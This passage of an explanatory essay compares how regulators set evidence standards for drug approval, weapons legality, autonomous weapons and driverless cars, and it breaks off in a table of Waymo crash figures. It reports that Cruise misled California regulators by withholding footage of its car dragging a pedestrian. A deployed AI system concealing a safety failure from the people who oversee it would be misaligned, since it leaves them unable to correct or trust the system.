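Biogen's explanation was that ENGAGE patients had received less of the drug. It had raised the maximum dose for carriers of a risk gene partway through, and the ENGAGE patients who received the most aducanumab did about as well as those in EMERGE. But Biogen had picked this group after seeing the results. The FDA's own statistician, Tristan Massie, thought the EMERGE result might be due to chance, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. The placebo group in that trial had declined unusually fast. The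 drug also causes brain swelling and small bleeds, so some patients could have worked out that they were taking it.

The agency was divided before its advisers met. Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab* reported that the agency's briefing document called the EMERGE result persuasive despite ENGAGE, while the statistical reviewers wanted a new trial. When the advisers met in November 2020, some objected to the voting questions, which asked them to consider EMERGE separately from ENGAGE. On the final question, whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

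Seven months later the FDA approved the drug on a different endpoint. Billy Dunn, the head of the agency's neuroscience office, wrote to the committee's chairman that the conflicting trials had led staff to reconsider accelerated approval (Dunn, 2021, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*). They had concluded that aducanumab clearly reduced plaque and that less plaque was reasonably likely to mean slower decline. Dunn acknowledged that the advisers had not directly discussed this route. According to Alzforum, the agency gave Biogen nine years to confirm the benefit.

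The case for approval was that patients had no treatment for the underlying disease and might lose years of memory while Biogen ran another trial, so waiting had a negative value in the break-even formula. Plaque was also a plausible surrogate. Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* reported that FDA reviewers cited data from two similar antibodies in its favour. But the drug also cleared plaque in ENGAGE, where patients did not decline more slowly. The FDA also chose the surrogate as the basis for approval after seeing both sets of results. A fixed endpoint is meant to prevent this kind of choice, although here the regulator made it rather than the sponsor.

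Three of the advisers resigned in protest at the approval. Approval also didn't guarantee that patients would get the drug. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and later halved it. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, announced that if a drug of this kind had only accelerated approval, it would pay for it only in clinical trials. Biogen withdrew its European application the same month, after the European Medicines Agency had recommended rejecting it. In December, a congressional investigation criticised the FDA for working with Biogen on the briefing document for the advisers. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial early, so nobody learned whether aducanumab slows the disease.

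At the end of 2022, Congress changed accelerated approval so that the FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Sponsors must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the sponsor neglects it. These changes make it harder to leave a drug's benefit unconfirmed for nine years, but the FDA can still rely on a surrogate after a drug has failed on a clinical endpoint.

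A related antibody, lecanemab, later slowed decline by 27%, or 0.45 points on the same scale, in a trial of about 1,800 patients. Pink Sheet reported that the FDA saw this as vindicating its approach. All six advisers on a panel voted in the drug's favour in 2023. Lecanemab's success makes amyloid a more credible surrogate than it was in 2021, but it can't show that aducanumab worked, and the FDA didn't have this evidence when it made its decision on aducanumab.

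### A significance level for each disease

The usual 2.5% level does not depend on how dangerous the disease is, yet wrongly rejecting a drug does far more harm if the patients are dying of pancreatic cancer than if they have mild anaemia. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) turns this argument from inductive risk into a calculation of the level that would minimise the expected harm to patients for each disease.

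An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, gives the working. They measure harm per patient on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug costs 0.07, the average harm they attribute to side effects of medical treatment. Rejecting a drug that works costs as much as the disease itself, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The regulator should approve the drug when

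(chance that it is useless) × 0.07 < (chance that it works) × severity

This is the break-even formula again, with the severity of the disease as B and 0.07 as L. A drug is worth approving if the chance that it is useless is below severity / (severity + 0.07). For pancreatic cancer the limit is 91%, so a drug that is 90% likely to be useless would still be worth approving. For prostate cancer the limit is 42%.

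To turn these limits into significance levels, Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of all candidate drugs work and that a working drug has a small effect, one-eighth of the normal variation between patients. They also count the harm to trial participants who take a useless drug and to everyone who waits while a working drug is tested. They find the trial size and significance level that together minimize expected harm.

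| Disease | Severity | Limit on the chance that the drug is useless | Best significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 91% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 88% | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 72% | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 63% | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 42% | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 42% | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Both versions compare their ranges with the 2.5% level of a single trial. If the FDA requires two trials, the level is effectively 0.06%, which is far too strict for every disease in the table. For diabetes, the level for one trial is about twice the model's optimum, and the level for two is about a twentieth of it.

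The model is useful because it reveals the value judgments implicit in the convention. By the same calculation, a standard trial with a 2.5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a working drug would be ideal only for a mild disease (severity 0.02) that affects about 17,500 Americans. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the 2.5% level to quality control in manufacturing, so it was not chosen with such a disease in mind.

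The recommended levels are much less secure than the criticism of the convention, because they depend heavily on the assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that the best level for pancreatic cancer drugs would rise from 27.9% to 51.2% if 60% of them worked. But most drugs for this cancer have failed in late trials, and if only 10% worked, the same equations would give a level of about 4%.

The model's estimate of the harm from rejecting a good drug is also doubtful. It counts the entire burden of the disease, as though every effective drug were a cure, even though the model assumes a small effect. If a pancreatic cancer drug removed only a tenth of that burden, the best level would again be about 4%. The model also uses the same figure for side effects, 0.07, for every disease, although many cancer drugs are unusually toxic. Montazerhodjat and Lo accept that results from earlier trials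 of the drug could replace this figure.

A laxer level would also lead companies to enter more weak candidates into trials. At 27.9%, a company with five useless drugs would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one of them through a trial. The share of tested drugs that work would fall, which would lower the best level. A regulator would have to predict how companies would respond before setting the level.

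Agreeing on a significance level for Alzheimer's disease would not have settled the argument over aducanumab. The EMERGE trial would have passed at either 2.5% or 5.1%, and the ENGAGE trial would have failed at both. The advisers and the agency disagreed about how to weigh these conflicting trials and whether to trust plaque as an endpoint.

### One trial by default

In an opinion article in the New England Journal of Medicine on 18 February 2026, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one trial would be the new default. A company now needs one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, which may come from a drug's mechanism, animal studies, related drugs or patients' records. Makary and Prasad reserved the right to ask for more, for example when the mechanism is unclear or the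 trial uses a surrogate endpoint.

The law didn't need to change, because Congress had allowed approval on one trial plus supporting evidence since 1997. The FDA was already approving many drugs this way. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that, from 2017, the most common number of studies behind a new drug was one. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former commissioner Robert Califf said that over half of approvals already rested on one trial plus supporting evidence. The new default matters most for drugs outside cancer and rare diseases, because companies developing them had still expected to run two trials. FDA staff who want a second trial for these drugs now have to explain why.

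Prasad and Makary argued that a second trial costs between $30 million and $150 million and can delay a drug by years. They also argued that two trials with a poor comparison group or a dubious endpoint can mislead as easily as one, and that reviewers could examine a single trial more closely. Makary had earlier told STAT, in *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, that one trial can achieve the same statistical power.

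He was right about the statistics, if the single trial is larger and has to meet a stricter significance level. Two trials that each have an 80% chance of detecting a working drug will both succeed 64% of the time, and a useless drug has a 1-in-1,600 chance of passing both. A single trial with about 1.6 times as many patients as either could match both figures with 18% fewer patients overall. But Prasad and Makary didn't ask for a stricter significance level. At the usual level, a useless drug has a 1-in-40 chance of passing a single trial, and the confirmatory evidence has to make up the difference.

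Some confirmatory evidence can't do that. Companies usually start a large trial because a drug has a plausible mechanism and encouraging animal results, so useless drugs that get this far tend to have them too. Aducanumab had a clear mechanism and a strong effect on plaque. If Biogen had run only EMERGE, the FDA would have had one positive trial on a clinical endpoint, supported by biological evidence, and no ENGAGE to cast doubt on it. A second trial also exposes more patients to the drug. If 1,000 people take it and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330. With 2,000 people, that upper limit falls to about 1 in 670.

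Much of the criticism concerned procedure. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted and why the agency had not published draft guidance with the announcement. Califf found the article's scientific factors reasonable but thought the article was too short for a change of policy. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer centre for many years, said the change and the way the agency announced it were among his reasons for leaving.

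The FDA followed with draft guidance in June 2026 and took comments until 22 September, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Under the draft, a weaker single trial would need more confirmatory evidence, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*. The FDA also prefers clinical endpoints to surrogates in the draft, where they are feasible. By then Makary had resigned and Prasad had left his post. On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Sara Brenner acting commissioner, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*. She is the second acting commissioner since Makary left in May.

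## Who decides whether a new weapon is lawful?

A government that wants a new weapon decides for itself whether the weapon is lawful, whereas a drug company has to convince an outside agency that its product works. The government's duty to decide comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that limits how states may fight. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances", according to the text in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) online casebook. Lawyers call this check a weapons review.

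No outside body examines the result. The state doesn't have to publish its findings or even tell other governments that it has carried out a review. Article 36 also doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be or whether the state should approve a weapon when the evidence is inconclusive.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but according to the ICRC's *Review of new weapons*, only a few countries are known to have formal review procedures. Around the year 2000 these included Australia, Germany, Norway, Sweden and the United States, and researchers have since put the number at about 20. It could be higher, because states can keep their reviews secret. The United States never ratified the protocol but has reviewed its weapons since 1974 under its own policy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) considers whether the duty to review weapons has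 also become customary law, which would bind states that never joined.

### How a review works

The usual method comes from *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand 2006), which the ICRC published for governments. Suppose an army wants to buy a new artillery shell.

The reviewers begin with specific bans. Treaties prohibit poison, chemical and biological weapons, and weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays can't detect. Whether a weapon is lawful can depend on which treaties the state has joined. A shell that scatters bomblets is unlawful for the more than 100 parties to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, but the United States and Russia have not joined.

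If no specific ban applies, the reviewers ask whether the shell would cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering" to enemy soldiers. In 1996 the International Court of Justice described this as more harm than an army must cause to pursue legitimate military aims. To protect civilians, the reviewers also ask whether the shell is indiscriminate, meaning that soldiers can't aim it at a particular military target or can't limit its effects. The standard example of an indiscriminate weapon is the V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which could hit a city but not a chosen factory. The guide also covers severe damage to the environment.

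A weapon that passes these tests may still be unlawful in some settings. An inaccurate shell might be lawful in a desert but not in a town, so the reviewers can approve it on condition that commanders keep it away from populated areas. They only have to consider a weapon's normal, expected use, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

The specific bans work much like rules, but the ban on "superfluous injury" is a standard. Reviewers have to weigh a soldier's wounds against a military advantage without a common unit for measuring them.

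### The attempt to measure unnecessary suffering

In 1997 the ICRC tried to replace this weighing with numbers. A group of doctors led by Robin Coupland, a surgeon who advised the organisation on the effects of weapons, launched the SIrUS Project, named after the initials of "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". They drew on published casualty figures from earlier wars and on the ICRC's own records of more than 26,000 wounded people. They proposed that a weapon should count as causing superfluous injury if its design made any one of these effects foreseeable:

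- a specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement;
- the death of more than 25% of casualties in the field, or of more than 5% of those who reach hospital;
- grade 3 wounds on the Red Cross scale, which have at least 10 centimetres of broken skin along with a deep cavity or badly shattered bone;
- injuries for which doctors have no well-recognised and proven treatment.

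The doctors set the limits near the upper end of the harm that ordinary bullets and shells had done in past wars. Like Starr's method for nuclear power, this approach used existing practice to judge what is acceptable. The doctors were also worried about future weapons, and Coupland and Herby (2000) warned in *The SIrUS Project* of beams and waves that might act on the central nervous system and cause depression or convulsions. The criteria would have let a reviewer reject such a weapon before anyone used it.

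Governments and military lawyers objected that the criteria looked only at the injury and ignored the military purpose. The law forbids suffering that is unnecessary, so a dreadful wound may be lawful if a less harmful weapon could not have done the job. Donna Verchio, a US Air Force lawyer, made her view clear in the title of a 2001 article, *Just Say No!*

The mortality limits also partly measured medical care. If a rifle hits 100 soldiers, 20 might die in the field if their army has rescue helicopters and 35 if it doesn't, so the same rifle would pass when used against one army and fail against the other. Accepted weapons could fail too, since a direct hit from an artillery shell kills most people and leaves very large wounds in the rest. The ICRC's records also came from people who had survived long enough to reach its hospitals. Many were civilians, and the staff often didn't know which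 weapon had hurt them.

The ICRC made a concession on military purpose. In their progress report, Coupland and Herby proposed that if a weapon would cause one of the effects listed in the criteria, the state should weigh its military usefulness against that effect and ask whether another lawful weapon could do the same job. This version was much closer to the existing law, but it still contained the contested figures. After a meeting with government experts in Switzerland in January 2001, the ICRC withdrew the criteria and concentrated on helping states conduct reviews.

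The critics were right that a fixed death rate is a poor test of a weapon's design, but they offered no better measure. Under the 2006 guide, reviewers should still consider the likely size of wounds and the death rate, with no limit given for either. Two states can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same wound data and both comply with Article 36.

### The line on blinding lasers

States had already shown that they could agree on a limit when they negotiated about a single weapon. By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes at long range. Lawyers for the US Army had concluded in 1988 that such lasers would be lawful, arguing that blindness was no worse than the death or maiming that other weapons cause. The ICRC's doctors disagreed, and the organisation campaigned for a ban.

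In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol on blinding lasers under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which states ban or restrict particular weapons. The protocol bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, which it defines as sight worse than 20/200 with both eyes and no prospect of recovery. A person with 20/200 sight sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200.

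The figure defines blindness, but whether a weapon is banned depends on its purpose. An army may still use a laser rangefinder that sometimes blinds people by accident, although it must take precautions. This narrow wording let armies keep the lasers they relied on, and they gave up little because few had bought lasers meant to blind.

The same conference failed to agree on landmines, which armies had stockpiled by the million. Supporters of a ban could not prove that mines caused superfluous injury. Governments that favored a ban later negotiated one outside the CCW and signed it in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

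### Control or judgement

Autonomous weapons can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Since 2013, campaigners have argued that people must keep "meaningful human control" over them, and in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) the ICRC urges states to preserve it. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise that judgment.

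Both phrases describe matters of degree, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same weapon. Suppose a commander launches a drone to circle over 100 square kilometres for six hours and attack any enemy radar it finds. The commander knows the area, the likely targets and the drone's test results, but can't call it back. An American official could reasonably say that the commander exercised judgement in deciding to launch. A supporter of meaningful human control would ask whether anyone could still understand and limit what the drone did in the fifth hour, when a radar might have moved next to a school.

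The US government told other states in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and does not always require manual control. This is sensible for a ship's defences, which may have only seconds to stop a missile, but someone still has to decide what "appropriate" means for each weapon. Since 2021 the ICRC has tried to make its own phrase more specific by urging states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to limit what the rest can target and where and for how long they can be used. A reviewer can check whether a weapon has a time limit, although "meaningful" remains vague.

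### The Pentagon's senior review

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, adds a review by senior officials to the ordinary legal review. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a weapon needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development. It needs a second approval before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the one for research and engineering. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base from incoming missiles.

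The developer has to test the hardware and software under realistic conditions. The weapon must work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. It must also keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for input. Failures must be rare and their consequences limited, but the directive doesn't say how rare, so the officials who review a weapon have no figure to apply, whereas aviation regulators do.

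In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive had not yet required a senior review for any weapon. The outlet suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or officials had granted waivers. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", a power that Human Rights Watch (2023) called a significant loophole. Urgency can be a good reason to accept more risk, because soldiers may die while they wait for a weapon, but the official who judges the urgency works for the department that wants the weapon.

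Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver why it was issued, which weapon it covers and how long it will last, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. This makes a waiver harder to hide from Congress, but the committees receive the notice after the decision.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* noted that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer change it without Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the draft also makes "appropriate levels of human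 judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to record how it chose its targets.

The draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work in realistic conditions. That office faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and a demanding evidence standard has little effect if too few people are available to test weapons against it.

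### Weapons that change after approval

A weapon that learns from new data, unlike a shell, may behave differently after it passes review, so the reviewers' evidence can go out of date while the weapon is in use. The ICRC guide already calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon. Directive 3000.09 requires new testing when a system's behaviour changes, for example through machine learning.

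Frequent software updates can multiply the amount of testing a weapon needs. Suppose reviewers want to be 95% confident that a drone mistakes a civilian lorry for a tank less than once in 1,000 encounters. By the same arithmetic as for flight software, they need about 3,000 varied test encounters without a mistake. If engineers retrain the drone every week, fully testing each version would take about 156,000 encounters a year.

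Reviewers could skip the full test for small updates, but 50 small updates may add up to a drone that chooses targets in a way nobody has approved. An army can avoid this problem by freezing the software in the field and releasing new versions only after testing. However, an enemy who finds a weakness can then exploit it until the next release. Reviewers could also approve a range of changes in advance, along with tests that each update must pass, but someone would then have to predict which changes are harmless.

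It is also unclear what counts as part of a weapon. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that finds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Under a narrower definition, lawyers might review a missile carefully but never examine the program that recommended its target. Article 36 covers any "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, which arguably includes such programs, but each state interprets that phrase for itself.

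### The UN talks

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. According to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a new protocol, and about 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

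JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Russia argued the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, while the United States wanted voluntary norms. Most other governments thought those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. Russia is partly right, because an autonomous weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians is already unlawful. But existing law lets each state's own reviewers decide whether a weapon can tell them apart well enough.

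The negotiators spent the last night revising a few words. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes for Lex International, which supports a treaty. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms. By half past three, states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

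A group of government experts will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The choice of verb in the mandate may matter less than the night's argument suggests, because Russia or the United States could have blocked the final text even under a mandate to "negotiate".

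Some observers now want to move the negotiations out of the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did. That would let willing states agree on stricter rules, probably without the countries that make the most advanced weapons. It would also be harder to draw a line for autonomous weapons than for blinding lasers, which diplomats could define by the injury they were built to cause. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and it already exists in missile defences that armies would refuse to give up.

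### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American company Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restriction beyond the law. The disagreement became public in February 2026, and the Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* noted that the definitions in Directive 3000.09 had come up in the dispute.

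Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The company also thought that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do. A manufacturer often knows a product's weaknesses better than its customers do. Anthropic was free to decline a contract, and the Pentagon could buy from another company if it disliked Anthropic's terms.

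The Pentagon replied that elected governments and their armed forces, rather than private suppliers, should decide how to fight within the law. Officials said they had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared but did not want to ask a company's permission in the middle of an operation. They also feared that Anthropic could change or withdraw a model that soldiers depended on.

The argument about democratic authority is serious, because Anthropic answers to its shareholders and can change its terms when it likes, which makes its policy a weak substitute for public law. But the Pentagon's own lawyers and officials decide which weapons are lawful, largely in private, so in practice "any lawful use" means any use the Pentagon approves. Anthropic's terms would have been one of the few limits the department could not waive alone. The argument also does not show why the government needed a security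 designation when it could have ended the contract.

The June order that told the Pentagon to update its directive also addressed this dispute. It bars AI companies from withdrawing a model from military use on their own, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. An analysis by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use. The order places responsibility for the use of AI within the military chain of command.

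Anthropic challenged two Pentagon designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

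The California court considered why the government had punished the company, while the appeals court considered whether the company's control over its models could be dangerous. Both courts can be right, since a government can retaliate against a supplier that also poses a real risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to select a target, which the Pentagon would decide in its own review.

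## How safe must a driverless car be before it may carry passengers?

A company that wants to carry passengers in driverless cars in California needs permission from public authorities, whereas the Pentagon reviews its own autonomous weapons. Britain is preparing a system similar to California's. Both governments make safe driving a condition of the licence, but neither has set a number for how safe the car must be. Human drivers are a natural benchmark, but people disagree about which drivers to use.

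### Which drivers to compare it with

In 2022 Britain's two Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, set out three possible standards for a driverless car: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), everyone who answered the Commissions' consultation wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general. They disagreed about how much safer, and the Commissions left the choice to ministers.

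In 2017, a German government ethics commission proposed that authorities should license automated driving only if it can be expected to cause less total harm than human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". American vehicle law aims instead to protect the public from "unreasonable risk", and a draft United Nations regulation would require manufacturers to show that their driving systems are free of it.

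The same car can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the average driver in a city has four injury crashes per million miles, a careful one has two and a driverless car has three. The car is safer than the average driver but not the careful one. Whether it makes the city safer depends on how its passengers would otherwise have travelled. It prevents crashes if they would have driven home drunk, and adds them if they would have taken a bus.

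Whether the risk is unreasonable also depends on what the company could have done about it. A car that crashes only once per million miles might still pose an unreasonable risk if engineers had left a known fault unrepaired. ISO 26262, an engineering standard for car electronics, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts", so engineers who apply it still have to decide what society accepts.

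### "Careful and competent" in British law

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* combines two of these ideas. Ministers may authorise a vehicle if it can drive itself legally and to "an acceptably safe standard", and they must judge this with the help of a Statement of Safety Principles. Ministers write the statement, but Parliament set its two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them.

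Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the first statement, and ministers can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until that statement takes effect. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House votes against them.

The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the law on human driving. Courts use it to judge whether a person drove carelessly or dangerously, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. A careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

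The Department for Transport published its draft statement on 17 June 2026. Parliament had allowed a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and the department chose "equivalent". It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard or found a way to measure one, and that the draft UN regulation uses the same comparison. It also thought that stricter rules would delay cars that could prevent crashes. Some people who gave evidence to the department thought the standard was too low for machines that never get tired.

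Most of the draft's ten principles describe how a driverless car should behave. It should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, act predictably and stay within the conditions it was built for. The department rejected a numerical target because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, and because crash figures are available only after the cars are on the road.

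Behaviour is much easier to test than a crash rate. An examiner can check whether a car slows down for a child half hidden by a parked van. But the department assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will, as a group, be as safe as careful drivers. That doesn't follow, since a car could pass every test and then fail in a situation nobody had thought to test. The Act partly addresses this problem by requiring ministers to monitor the cars and report on their safety each year.

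By December 2026 the statement still had no legal force. The consultation closed on 9 September, and ministers planned to lay the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association. The full framework was expected in late 2027, according to a letter to a parliamentary committee summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026). When MPs debated the rules on 25 November, the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that the government would keep monitoring vehicles once they were in use (Salisbury, 2026). The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft set no requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the cars.

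Companies can start carrying passengers sooner under a separate permit. The government grants the permit, but in London it must first get the consent of Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that TfL had not yet said how it would decide whether to consent. The committee doubted that safety figures from American cities would hold on London's streets, and wanted the government to give TfL the whole licensing power.

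### California's permits and the Cruise crash

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. A company applying for deployment must certify that it has tested its cars and is satisfied that they are safe for the state's roads, but it doesn't have to beat a set crash rate. To charge passengers for driverless rides, it also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

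In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars were getting in the way of fire crews, but the city could not veto the decision.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the commission suspended the company's passenger service the same day.

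The DMV said the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video, but a law firm hired by Cruise later found that the company's staff had not told regulators about the dragging and had relied on the video to show it.

The DMV made this decision because the dragging exposed a fault in software that the whole fleet used, and because it could no longer trust the company that supplied much of its evidence. Cruise's overall crash rate played little part, since one more injury hardly changes a fleet's statistics and a human driver had caused the first collision. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software. It never reopened its driverless service, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the business in December 2024.

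No federal agency had to approve Cruise's service before it began. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicles, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. A manufacturer needs an exemption if its car doesn't meet a standard, for example because it has no brake pedal. Otherwise the agency mostly acts once cars are on the road, when it can investigate defects and order recalls. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

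Under the 2024 Act, British ministers will be able to suspend a car's authorisation while they investigate a suspicion that it has broken a traffic law or no longer drives safely. TfL has no such power under the passenger permits, because it has a say only when it gives or refuses consent.

### 275 million miles without a death

A regulator who wanted proof before deployment would run into a problem that Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In 2013 Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the same arithmetic as for flight software, a company that wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse must drive them this far without a death:

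3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover roughly 275 million miles, but a large commercial fleet can do it much sooner.

The required test mileage depends on which drivers the regulator compares the car with. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher American rate for 2022, 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, which would reduce the requirement to about 224 million miles. Comparing the car with sober drivers would increase it. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers account for very few of the miles, the rate without those crashes is about 0.64, and the requirement rises to about 470 million miles.

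Even a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would have only about a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% improvement, and 215 billion if the cars were only 5% safer. They concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving before release, and recommended pilot services along with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

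Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can provide useful evidence about them sooner. By the same method, a company would need 161 million miles to demonstrate a 20% reduction in reported injuries.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has now driven far enough for that comparison. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average local drivers would have had over the same distance.

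| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Any injury | 82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

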